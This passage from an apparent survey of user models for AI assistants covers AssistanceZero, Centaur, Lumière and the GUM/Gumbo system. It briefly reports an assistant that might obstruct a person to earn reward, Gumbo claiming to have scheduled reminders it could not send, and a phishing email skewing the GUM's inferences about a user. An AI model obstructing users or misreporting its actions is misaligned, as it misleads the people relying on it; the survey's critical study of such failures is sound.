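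The method has no advantage in several conditions:

- When checking is cheap, looking one step ahead is enough. At ρ = 0.18, users in the corridor would accept a direct jump to the right end 95% of the time, and the full planner did no better than the best one-step planner.
- When the shared steps are valuable enough, simple proposals that suit everyone do nearly as well.
- When users don't mind the wrong probe much (a value of −1), their answers reveal too little, so the planner goes straight for a goal and succeeds about as often as the others.

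The probes in this task reveal the user's goal, whereas the information formula is about ρ. Neither simulation isolates the benefit of making a proposal to learn how hard someone finds checking. The users also followed the same response model that the assistant used to interpret them.

Using the method on real code would require a better measure of distance. A change that renames a variable in a thousand places may be easier to check than a one-line change to a password check. Zhu and colleagues suggest learning a measure for each kind of task, which in programming might be based on dependencies between parts of the code. The planner would also need to be faster. Even in the corridor, which has only 19 states, it has to consider about 1.5 million cases per turn, covering every pair of proposals, every combination of answers and 1,152 possible users.

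### Do real people reject what they cannot check?

Zhu and colleagues cite studies, including observations and surveys of programmers, which report that people struggle with suggestions that are too large or too hard to verify. These studies support the idea that checking is a burden, but they don't show how often people turn down a change they would have wanted if they could have checked it.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions that developers at a large technology company had accepted or rejected. Developers accepted more often if they, or others on the same project, had accepted many suggestions before. Accepted suggestions also tended to come after longer gaps between suggestions and after less existing code in the file.

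The results give little direct support for a penalty on size. Jiang and colleagues considered the average length of the suggestions each developer had received, but do not list it among the significant differences. This is a weak test, because an average over a developer's history is little evidence of whether a particular suggestion was too long. The logs also do not record whether the rejected code was good, so they cannot be used to separate bad suggestions from good ones that were hard to check.

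Jiang and colleagues' program predicted acceptance with 92% accuracy on a data set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. Its most important inputs were the version of the programming software and the developer's past acceptance rate. A high past rate could mean that someone finds checking easy, receives better suggestions, or accepts suggestions readily. Zhu and colleagues' user model has no parameter for a general readiness to accept, so it would have to attribute that readiness to the person's preferences, ρ or κ. Developers can also accept part of a suggestion or edit it afterwards, while the simulated users could only accept or reject a whole suggestion.

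A more direct experiment would offer people the same improvement either as one large change or as a series of small ones. The experiment might also show that some people accept large changes without reading them. The user model cannot represent this behavior, because in the model, making a change harder to check never makes a person more likely to accept it.

### Answering to steer the assistant

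People may also reject a proposal to influence what the assistant does next, like the viewer who withheld a "like" to avoid being shown fifty similar videos. Zhu and colleagues' assistant would take such a rejection as a sign that the proposal was unwanted or too hard to check.

Katt and Kaski (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a user model for people who do this. It has three parts: the person's true preferences, their picture of what the AI believes and how it learns, and an objective for what they want the AI to believe. The person imagines how each possible answer would change the AI's beliefs, then chooses by the Boltzmann rule:

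p(answer) ∝ exp(utility to the person of what they expect the AI to believe after this answer)

For example, suppose a music service estimates that someone would rate jazz at 3 out of 10, and their true rating is 6. If the service averages each new answer with its old estimate, an honest 6 moves the estimate to 4.5, while an exaggerated 9 moves it to 6. But if the service replaces its old estimate with the latest answer, the exaggerated 9 moves the estimate to 9, while an honest answer would have moved it to 6. If the service correctly modeled this person as expecting averaging, it could infer from the 9 that their true rating is 6.

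To make this inference, the AI has to interpret each answer in light of the earlier questions and answers, because the person was responding to what they thought the AI already believed. The usual method instead treats each answer as a separate noisy measurement of the person's preferences.

Katt and Kaski ran two simulations, which they also report in *ToM4AI 2026*, a proceedings volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. In one, an AI searched for a user's favourite option by asking them to score options. Users who understood the AI gave scores that led it to better options than honest scores did. Users who were wrong about the AI's starting beliefs made its choices worse.

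In the other simulation, users chose which items to label as liked or disliked for a recommender system. The system learned well from randomly chosen items. It learned much more slowly when users labelled their favourites and the items that were almost good enough, although Katt and Kaski consider this a reasonable way to choose.

The search experiment gave the steered answers to a standard AI that took them at face value. It shows how much steering can matter, but not whether an AI that models steering would do better. Katt and Kaski say that their simulated users' behaviour is not always intuitive and that its realism needs more study. They also leave open what the AI should assume about how the person understands the AI. In the Twenty Questions study by Çelikok and colleagues, ten human participants did better with an AI that allowed for steering.

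### Acting to teach

People can also steer an assistant by choosing actions in their own work that make their goal clear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding one block each to a stack of two. The person wants either shape A, with both new blocks at the side, or shape B, with one at the side and one on top, but the robot doesn't know which.

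A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person builds as if they were alone. Someone who wants A must place their block at the side, while someone who wants B could start with either block and would choose the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A is b, then after seeing a block placed at the side it becomes

b / [b + (1 − b) / 2] = 2b / (1 + b)

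With b = 0.3, this is only 46%, so the robot still expects B and places its block on top. If the person instead starts on top, the robot is sure they want B and places its block at the side. So the robot builds B whatever the person does. This happens whenever b is below one third, even if the person never makes a mistake.

The paper's alternative is a robot that expects people to teach it. It models a person who wants B and knows how the ordinary robot would respond. If this person starts on top, the ordinary robot will almost certainly finish the shape correctly, but if they start at the side, there is more risk that it will add another block there. A person who wants B should therefore start on top, so the alternative robot treats a block at the side as evidence for A. It becomes certain of A if people choose reliably enough.

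The inference depends on how reliably the person chooses, which β measures. With b = 0.3 and the paper's usual noise setting for the imagined robot's response, a block at the side raises the probability of A to 93% if β is 5. If β is 1, the probability rises to only 49%, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. Someone who wants B, for example, loses nothing by starting on top. The proof does not cover the earlier paperclip example, because the person there gave up 0.1 on their own items to teach the robot.

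The paper had no human participants, and it acknowledges an existing objection that this kind of robot depends on whether people actually teach. In the block example, suppose 30% of people want A and nobody chooses their action to teach. The ordinary robot always builds B, which is right 70% of the time. The robot that expects teaching is right for everyone who wants A but only half of those who want B, or 65% overall. It does better than the ordinary robot if more than one in seven of the people who want B deliberately start on top. If only 10% of people want A, that share has to exceed 78%.

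The paper defends this kind of robot by arguing that it responds more to what people do, even if its assumptions about them are wrong. Someone who has learned what it expects can get either shape from it, but can't get A from the ordinary robot.

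## Learning a user model from recorded behaviour

Most of the user models so far use rules that a modeller wrote, such as how memories fade or how the effort of checking grows with the size of a change. Even the fast neural networks used in place of cognitive models learned from users simulated with such rules. A network can also learn directly from recordings of real people, without a theory of why they act as they do. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a user model for a construction game from recordings, trained an assistant with it, and tested the assistant on real players.

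### Helping to build an unseen house

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, in which players build with cubic blocks. The person and the assistant can both move around, place blocks and break them, but only the person sees a transparent blueprint of a house. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at over 10⁴⁰⁰, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. A particle filter could hold only a tiny fraction of these, so the assistant has to generalise from the houses it saw in training.

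The person and the assistant share one reward. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so placing a block raises the score on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while adding decorations requires a lot.

The researchers first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning by trial and error, but it did not help at all. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version they found built 7% of the house, but it was rewarded only for its own blocks. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

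### Four outputs and a tree search

AssistanceZero, the method they developed instead, separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A single neural network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take next
- a value, which estimates the total reward still to come
- a prediction of the goal, in the form of a probability for each block type at each position
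- a probability for each action the person could take next.

A tree search then plays out possible futures, much as De Peuter and Kaski's planner did. Each simulation goes through these steps:

1. The search picks an assistant action, using the score below.
2. It draws an action for the person from the fourth output.
3. It works out what the world would look like after both actions, and uses the predicted goal to estimate their reward.
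4. It repeats this until it reaches a situation that it has not simulated before. There it takes the network's value estimate and passes the result back to all the actions that led there.

The score of an action *a* is

average result so far + c × π(*a*) × √N / (1 + n)

where π(*a*) is the probability from the first output, c is a constant, and N and n again count all simulations from this point and those that tried *a*. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, and π steers the search towards the few that are worth trying.

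In the third step, the person's action reveals something about the house, but the assistant has to act before seeing that action. If the simulated person puts glass in a wall, the goal prediction shifts towards a window there. The search therefore uses the updated prediction to evaluate the person's block and the earlier prediction to evaluate the assistant's.

During training, the assistant plays many games with a simulated user. The first output learns to match the actions the search chose, and the value output learns from the rewards that followed. The goal output learns from the true house, and the fourth learns from what the simulated user did next. The goal output tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so the researchers penalised it for drifting from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%.

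De Peuter and Kaski's planner took about 20 minutes per suggestion. AssistanceZero ran 20 simulations per action in its tests, which is fast enough for live play. It performed just as well without search, because the first output had already learned to predict what the search would choose.

### Which simulated builder to train with

The assistant learns what people do from its simulated partner, so the quality of its help depends on that partner. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight user models of three types.

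Two of the user models were near-optimal agents that had learned to build houses on their own. One used PPO with added randomness, which approximates the Boltzmann choice rule. The other used AlphaZero, the method behind programs that play chess and Go better than any human.

Three models used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a person's next action from the current situation. The data came from only 18 building sessions by five people. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. One network learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both.

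The last three combined each of these networks with planning, using piKL. This method runs a tree search with the score above, but π now comes from behaviour cloning. The larger c is, the more closely the simulated builder follows what people did in the recordings rather than pursuing the reward.

The table compares four of these models with real people. The prediction error is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what a person did. The imitation models in the table learned from all 18 sessions.

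| User model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with assistant | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Behaviour cloning with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
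| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%. For AlphaZero, that probability is 0.1%. Spreading the probability evenly over 20,000 actions would give an error of 9.9, so the PPO agent predicted people's actions worse than a uniform guess. It gave a high probability to the efficient move, but people often did something else.

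The near-optimal agents build too fast because they learned only to finish the house. They don't hesitate, take detours or misplace blocks the way a person using a mouse and keyboard does.

Behaviour cloning has the opposite problem, even though it predicts single actions best. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. When the network predicts a real person's next action, the person's earlier actions keep it in familiar situations, but when it builds alone, its own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar ones. If it makes an odd move 5% of the time, there is a 51% chance that it has made at least one after 14 moves. It may then be in a position that none of the 18 recordings contains, where its next prediction is likely to be worse, and its training does not teach it to get back to finishing the house.

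Planning makes the predictions slightly worse but brings the building speed close to that of real people. The match in speed is partly a result of tuning the parameter c. In five minutes, the simulated builder finished 60% of the house with c = 10, 44% with c = 30 and 36% with c = 50. The researchers chose c = 30 because it balanced speed against prediction error.

They then trained one assistant with each of the eight user models and tested every assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the near-optimal agents produced the worst. This is a practical argument against using the plain Boltzmann rule as a user model, at least in a task where people are slow and clumsy for reasons unrelated to what they want.

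### Results with simulated and real players

With the piKL model as the user, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the user had to place or break by 27%, from 245 to 179. The assistant built about a quarter of the house itself.

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that works like autocomplete, predicting the person's next action and taking it when confident. It saved 5 actions. After they fine-tuned it to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions, it saved 4. Predicting a person's next action is evidently a poor way to help them, because the person was about to do it anyway.

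Sixteen people took part in the study with real players. Each built the same house five times, first alone for practice and then once under each of four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an experienced human player. The order of the conditions varied, and participants did not know which assistant they had.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1, the imitator at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

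This is some of the best evidence so far that an assistant trained on a user model can help real people with a task with many steps. But the imitator learned from only nine sessions of human help, so its low rating may reflect a lack of data. Also, only the assistant trained with piKL was tested with real players, so the ranking of the eight user models is based on simulations.

### Goals are explicit, skill is not

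Anyone can inspect the assistant's beliefs about the house by reading its goal output, which might, for example, give a wooden roof a probability of 80%. The assistant has no such output for how skilled the person is, how far ahead they plan or what they have forgotten.

The model can still reflect differences between people indirectly. The cloned network takes the person's earlier actions into account, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that it may therefore represent a mixture of players with different levels of skill. The assistant's prediction of the person's next action also depends on the history, so it could give mistakes a higher probability for someone who has already made several. But nobody can read a skill level off the network, and it had little data on beginners, because the recordings came from five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The goal prediction would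 probably be less accurate for a player much clumsier than the simulated one, because the network would treat too many of their mistakes as evidence of their goals.

The piKL model also plans as if the assistant will do nothing. Unlike the teachers in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, it does not choose moves to reveal its goal to the assistant, and it does not leave tasks for the assistant to do.

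### Fitting one person from little data

A model of an average builder may be enough for sharing out blocks, but an assistant that adapts to one person needs to learn how that person differs from others, usually from little data. Chess is a good place to study this because online platforms hold billions of games.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program that predicts human moves instead of looking for the best ones. It has a separate version for each skill level. Its developers dropped tree search because it made the predictions worse. Similarly, adding planning to behaviour cloning in Minecraft slightly increased prediction error. Maia can do without planning because it only has to predict the next move, while the simulated Minecraft builder also had to finish a house.

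Later work adjusted Maia to individual players, but this improved its predictions only for people with about 5,000 recorded games. For people with 1,000 games, the adjusted model's predictions were worse than the original's. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate that playing 5,000 games takes around 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of players on the platform Lichess have played that many.

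Their own method, Maia4All, needs 20 games. It builds on Maia-2, a single network that has a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each of 11 levels of skill. The embedding changes which moves the network expects. Tang and colleagues adapt it in two stages:

1. They choose players with long records from every level, whom they call prototypes, and give each of them an embedding of their own. Training on these players makes the network sensitive to differences between individuals.
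2. For a new player, a second network compares the 20 games with the prototypes and finds the most similar ones. A weighted average of their embeddings serves as a first guess. The method then adjusts this guess to fit the new player's moves and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

The table shows how often each version predicted the moves of players who were not prototypes, given 20 games from each.

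| Version | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia-2, using only the player's level | 51.5% |
| Maia-2, adjusted directly to the player | 51.9% |
| With prototypes, starting from the player's level | 52.5% |
| With prototypes, starting from similar players | 53.2% |

The gains look small, but no model could get near 100% accuracy, since a player does not always make the same move in the same position. More games add little, with accuracy rising to 53.7% at about 500 games.

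The matching network can also recognise a prototype from 20 games. It picked the right one out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy, even though the best model predicts barely half of a player's moves, because small differences between players add up over many moves. If one player makes a certain kind of move 30% of the time and another makes it 25% of the time, a single choice hardly distinguishes them. But 20 games contain about 800 positions, and after that many such choices the odds in favour of the right player are typically about 170 to 1.

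All this depends on other people's data. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that the method needs around 2,500 games from each prototype. For 1,100 prototypes, that is about 2.75 million games. Few tasks outside chess have records like that. The paper also criticises the usual measure, the share of moves predicted correctly, because it ignores the natural variability of human choices. A program that always plays a person's favourite move could score well and still imitate them poorly.

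De Peuter and Kaski's assistant identified its users' bias parameters after two interactions, while the chess model used some 800 moves. The assistant needed so few because its designers had specified which biases to look for, and its simulated users had exactly those biases. The chess model assumes much less, but what it learns is less useful for giving advice. Its embeddings are arranged mostly by playing strength, with some spread that may reflect style. A coach can't tell from them whether someone loses because they look too few moves ahead or because they misjudge the positions they reach.

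### Centaur

Centaur is a model that applies learning from other people's records to psychology as a whole. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 experiments, in which some 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, every choice and its result. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices.

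They tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen. Its prediction error, measured the same way as for the Minecraft builders, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for a set of established cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task. These errors mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to what the participant actually did, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur predicted behaviour more accurately than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

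It also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. When the cover story of a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, its error was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the cognitive model. It predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although the training data contained no experiments on logical reasoning.

However, the comparison with cognitive models gives Centaur an advantage. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists normally fit such models to each person. Centaur reads everything the participant has done so far, so it can adjust its predictions to someone who, say, learns slowly. Its lead may therefore come partly from adapting to individuals, which the cognitive models could also have done if they had been fitted to each participant.

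Binz and colleagues identify individual differences as a gap in their data. They would like to add participants' age, personality and social background to the text so that a future model can take them into account. Their data also come mostly from Western, educated and relatively wealthy people.

### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can predict people's choices well but behave unlike people when it simulates behaviour over many steps.

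Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The first pays out more often until trial 50, when the odds reverse. The person notices after a few trials and switches for good. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice will get 98 of their last 99 choices right. But if the rule generates the choices itself, it will repeat its first choice forever. It predicts well only because it is given the person's real previous choice each time.

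Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task and two others. They found the following:

- In the slot-machine task, it predicted choices better than Llama but switched less clearly after the reversal when it played by itself. In some runs it never switched.
- In a second task, people explore more when they have more trials left in which to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised cognitive model, but did not show this effect when it ran alone.
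- In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it made far more errors than people do, and a specialised model was better at both prediction and simulation.

The first result is weaker evidence about people than the other two, because the choices to be predicted came from a simple learning model rather than human participants.

Binz and colleagues had already simulated Centaur on the second task and reached a different conclusion. They report that it earned about as much reward as people did (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two papers used different measures, which may explain part of the conflict, because a model can earn a human-like total without changing its choices over time as people do.

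The Minecraft experiments contain a small example of the same problem, since choosing a user model by prediction error alone would have meant choosing the slower builder. Adding what the person had just done to the cloned network's input reduced its prediction error from 2.40 to 1.89. But the network without this information built slightly faster by itself, finishing 22% of the house in five minutes, compared with 17% for the network that had it.

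Other critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks it appears to perform. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* altered its instructions to test whether it relies on superficial statistical cues, and argues that its understanding of instructions is fundamentally limited. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that a shortcut could account for much of its success. O'Grady (2025), in a news report for *Science*, describes objections that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and respond at superhuman speed. The objection about memory is fair, because an assistant that used Centaur to decide when to remind someone would presumably overestimate what that person can remember and fail to give reminders they need.

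Binz and colleagues do not seem to have answered these criticisms in detail. Live Science sent them questions about a later critical study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication.

### Does prediction amount to knowing the reasons?

Several philosophical objections would remain even if Centaur behaved exactly like people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing outputs cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no mechanism and the same method could probably fit any data with statistical regularities. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), Centaur performs a single task, continuing a story about someone in an experiment, rather than taking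 part in 160 different experiments.

Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted people with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent with only 35%. This shows that the trained model is specific to human behaviour, but it doesn't answer the objection in *Not Even Wrong* that the same training on an artificial agent's choices might have worked just as well.

The dispute matters less for an assistant than for psychology. Namazova and colleagues note that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, just as AlphaFold usefully predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. The AssistanceZero assistant helped people even though its user model does not explain why they build as they do. But an assistant does need to predict correctly how people will respond to its help, and recordings of people working alone may not contain that information. In the earlier example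 of the two doors, if nobody in the recordings had seen a sign, a model could fit people's choices perfectly and still be wrong about whether a sign would help.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one network on recordings of assisted sessions and another on recordings of solo sessions. The first predicted assisted players better, with an error of 2.06 against 2.15. The difference is small, perhaps because the helper only placed and broke blocks. Reminders and advice are meant to change what the person thinks, so solo recordings are likely to be a worse guide to their effects.

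A model that predicts behaviour well can also help researchers explain it. Binz and colleagues demonstrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had each rated both products as good or bad. The researchers gave the data to a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the three explanations in the original study, but much worse than Centaur did.

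The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule got wrong. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. This suggested that people weigh the number of good ratings and the reliability of the experts together. If the four experts have weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, a product that only the first expert likes scores 1 and one that only the third and fourth like scores 0.7, so the first product wins despite having fewer good ratings.

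A rule of this kind, fitted to each participant separately, matched the choices as well as Centaur did. It is also simple enough for an assistant to use, for example to point out a reliable expert's rating that someone is ignoring. The good fit does not prove that people combine the ratings this way, since a different rule might produce the same choices.

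## Describing a computer user in words

Binz and colleagues wrote out psychology experiments as text so that a language model could learn from them. A language model can also turn a record of what someone does on their computer into plain sentences about what they want, know and struggle with. An assistant can use these sentences to decide how to help. In the 1990s, researchers at Microsoft tried to build an assistant that could decide how to help, with a user model that experts put together by hand.

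### Lumière

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype that followed people's work in the spreadsheet program Excel, inferred what help they needed and offered it. The project began in 1993.

They first tested whether human experts could do this job. People with different levels of skill worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched a copy of their screen and typed advice, without knowing what the tasks were. The experts could identify people's goals but were usually unsure of them. Bad advice did harm because people took it seriously and tried out the features it mentioned, which the experts then took as confirmation that they had guessed the goal correctly. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated users would have ignored most of this advice. An assistant can make the experts' mistake if its user model does not account for how its own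 advice affects what people do.

Lumière's user model was a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by arrows. Each arrow represents a direct influence and has probabilities attached. In the model, a person's goals and competence with the software influence what help they need, and their needs influence actions such as pausing or searching through menus.

An example with invented numbers shows how the network weighs evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone needs help and, independently, a 20% chance that something has distracted them. They pause with probability 0.8 if either is true and 0.1 otherwise. After a pause, the probability that they need help is

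(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.45

If the user has also just searched through several menus, which people do with probability 0.6 when they need help and 0.1 when they don't, the probability that they need help rises to 83%. But if the added observation were instead that their phone rang, the probability would fall back to 20%, because the distraction fully explains the pause.

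Excel reported only single events, such as a click or a menu opening, rather than more meaningful actions such as "searching through menus". Horvitz and colleagues therefore wrote a small language for defining patterns of events, such as several events in a fixed order, or no action for a number of seconds after scrolling. The language could also adjust these times to a person's working speed. Older actions counted for less as evidence. For some kinds of action, experts specified how long an action kept its full weight and how quickly that weight then faded.

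The prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. It also kept a lasting profile of the tasks a person had completed and the help topics they had read, which it could use to update its estimate of what they needed.

In principle, an assistant should offer help when this has a higher expected utility than staying silent. If *p* is the probability that the person wants help, the condition is

*p* × benefit of help > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless interruption

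In the prototype, users set the threshold for *p* themselves. Horvitz and colleagues only experimented with calculating it from harms and benefits. A threshold of 80% suits someone who minds a needless interruption four times as much as they value timely help.

### What the Office Assistant left out

In January 1997, Microsoft released a product based on this research, the Office Assistant in Office 97, which many people remember as the paperclip Clippy. It covered far more than the prototype, with up to thousands of possible goals in each program. But it left out much of the user model:

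- It kept no persistent profile of the person.
- It did not reason about their competence.
- It used a small set of simple, recent actions instead of rich combinations of events over time.
- When someone typed a question, it ignored what they had just been doing.
- It did not offer help automatically on the basis of probability or expected utility. The results of its inference appeared only when the person asked for help.

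Clippy's reputation for interrupting people is therefore poor evidence against Lumière's way of deciding when to help, which the product did not use.

### Sentences with a confidence

Lumière could consider only the needs that its designers had put into the network. Horvitz later contributed to a system without this restriction. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a General User Model, or GUM, which consists of sentences about a person. It builds and updates them in five steps:

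1. **Observe.** When the person types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot. A model that can read images describes in text what is on the screen and what the person did.
2. **Audit.** A privacy filter decides whether the system may use this description.
3. **Propose.** A language model, Llama 3.3, explains what the observation suggests about the person and writes one or more statements. It gives each a confidence from 1 to 10 and a decay score for how quickly it will go out of date.
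4. **Retrieve.** The system searches for earlier statements on the same subject.
5. **Revise.** The language model compares the old and new statements, rewrites them where necessary and gives them new scores.

For example, one statement about Shaikh, with a confidence of 6, was that he periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After he sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the revised statement, with a confidence of 10, was that ice cream recipes regularly distracted him.

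The retrieval step favours recent statements by using

adjusted relevance = word-match score × exp(−2 × decay score × age in days)

A three-day-old statement keeps 55% of its relevance if its decay score is 0.1, and 3% if the score is 0.6. But elsewhere the paper gives a decay score of 1.0 to a lasting fact, that someone is a doctoral student. This formula would make that fact fade fastest, so the paper must have reversed the scale in one of the two places.

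The privacy filter is based on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the situation. The filter retrieves what the GUM already contains about the person's habits, then uses the language model to assess what kind of information is involved, who it is about, who would receive it, and whether they should. For example, if a professor who discusses money only with his spouse types a banking password, the filter should block it.

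### From an invitation to a suit

Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant called Gumbo that uses a GUM to make suggestions. In their main example, a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen. The GUM records with full confidence that the person has an invitation, because the screenshot shows it. It also records that they need to buy or rent a suit, but with a confidence of only 0.4 because this is a guess.

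Gumbo then retrieves related statements: the person is probably going to the wedding in Chicago (0.8), owns no formal clothes (0.6) and has to budget as a doctoral student (0.5). The language model uses these to generate five suggestions, including looking for cheap suit rentals in Chicago.

To decide whether to show a suggestion, Gumbo asks the language model for four numbers: the probability *P* that the person would find it useful, the benefit *B* if so, the cost *F* of an unwanted interruption, and the cost *M* of failing to help when the person needed it. It shows the suggestion if

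*P* × *B* − (1 − *P*) × *F* > −*P* × *M*

which is the same as *P* > *F* / (*B* + *M* + *F*).

Suppose *P* is 0.6 and the model scores *B* at 8, *F* at 4 and *M* at 6 on its scale from 1 to 10. The threshold is 4/18, or 0.22, so Gumbo shows the suggestion. If the wedding is months away and the person has a paper due tonight, the scores might be 3, 10 and 2. That raises the threshold to 0.67, so Gumbo does not show the suggestion.

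This rule favours interrupting. If the three scores are equal, a suggestion needs only a one-in-three chance of being useful, because a useful suggestion counts twice, as a benefit gained and as a loss avoided. In practice the rule allowed too many suggestions, which Shaikh and colleagues attribute to evaluating each one separately. They added a limit of one per minute, which would still allow 480 in an eight-hour day.

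Gumbo also does what it can without causing irreversible effects. For example, it searches for rental shops and reports what it finds, but it does not order a suit.

### How accurate were the sentences?

Eighteen people tested the GUM on their own email. Each gave it their last 200 messages and then judged ten of its statements, which the researchers had selected to cover different times and levels of confidence. Participants judged 76% of the statements to be correct, including all of those with the highest confidence.

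A version that only proposed statements, without retrieving or revising earlier ones, was 74% accurate, and a version that revised without the full retrieval step was 73% accurate, both about the same as the full system. However, participants preferred the full system's statements in 62% of direct comparisons.

The full system also had better confidence scores than the version without full retrieval. Shaikh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 for a correct statement, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17 and the other version 0.36. But giving every statement a confidence of 76%, the full system's average accuracy, would have scored 0.18, so its individual confidence scores added little information. Most of the error came from too little confidence in correct statements, which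 is the safer kind of error for an assistant.

Some of the statements, such as that a person values their privacy, would be true of almost anyone. One participant suggested that people use the GUM instead of zodiac signs. Mixing in statements written about other people would have shown how much of the accuracy comes from such general statements.

Participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy. One participant was surprised that the system named friends. Another, who had flagged three, described a statement based on a phishing email, which the GUM had wrongly treated as evidence of the participant's own interests. Anyone who can email a user can therefore change what the assistant infers about that user.

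### Five days with Gumbo

Five people who knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance then ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days. Gumbo only observed on the first day and made suggestions on the other four. Participants judged 79% of a sample of the GUM's statements to be correct. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get.

Five participants rated 25% of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Gumbo planned one participant's move to another city, working backward from the moving date and accounting for the budget and the roommate, although half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. For another participant, who was considering a new theoretical framework for their research, Gumbo outlined how the framework related to their work, in the format they normally used. Two of the five wanted to keep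 the system after the trial.

About 21% of the suggestions were reasonable ideas that failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It reported that it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, but it had no way to send them. It also connected a podcast to one participant's research without having listened to it. The connections were worthless, though the attempt did get the participant to listen. Other suggestions came when the person was finishing the task or had already finished it.

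Participants disagreed about statements that assessed them, such as that someone was struggling to fix bugs. One found these statements judgmental, and another felt validated by a statement about stress. A third wanted to see only the suggestions and hide anything about their abilities, even if it was true.

One participant objected that the GUM had stored inferences on sensitive topics. The privacy filter had let them through because the person had discussed these topics with others. This is a weakness of inferring privacy norms from behaviour, since people tell friends things they would not want a program to record.

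The trial didn't compare the assistant with one that lacked a GUM, so its results don't show how much the statements improved the suggestions. Real people did find some of the help valuable, which has not yet been shown for most of the user models in earlier sections.

### What a list of sentences lacks

A GUM can describe almost anything about a person, whereas Lumière's network was limited to a fixed set of variables. But unlike the network, a GUM's list of sentences doesn't specify how likely someone with a certain need is to take each action. By itself, "ice cream recipes regularly distract him" gives no probability that he will open a recipe in the next ten minutes, or that he would stop if the assistant hid the page.

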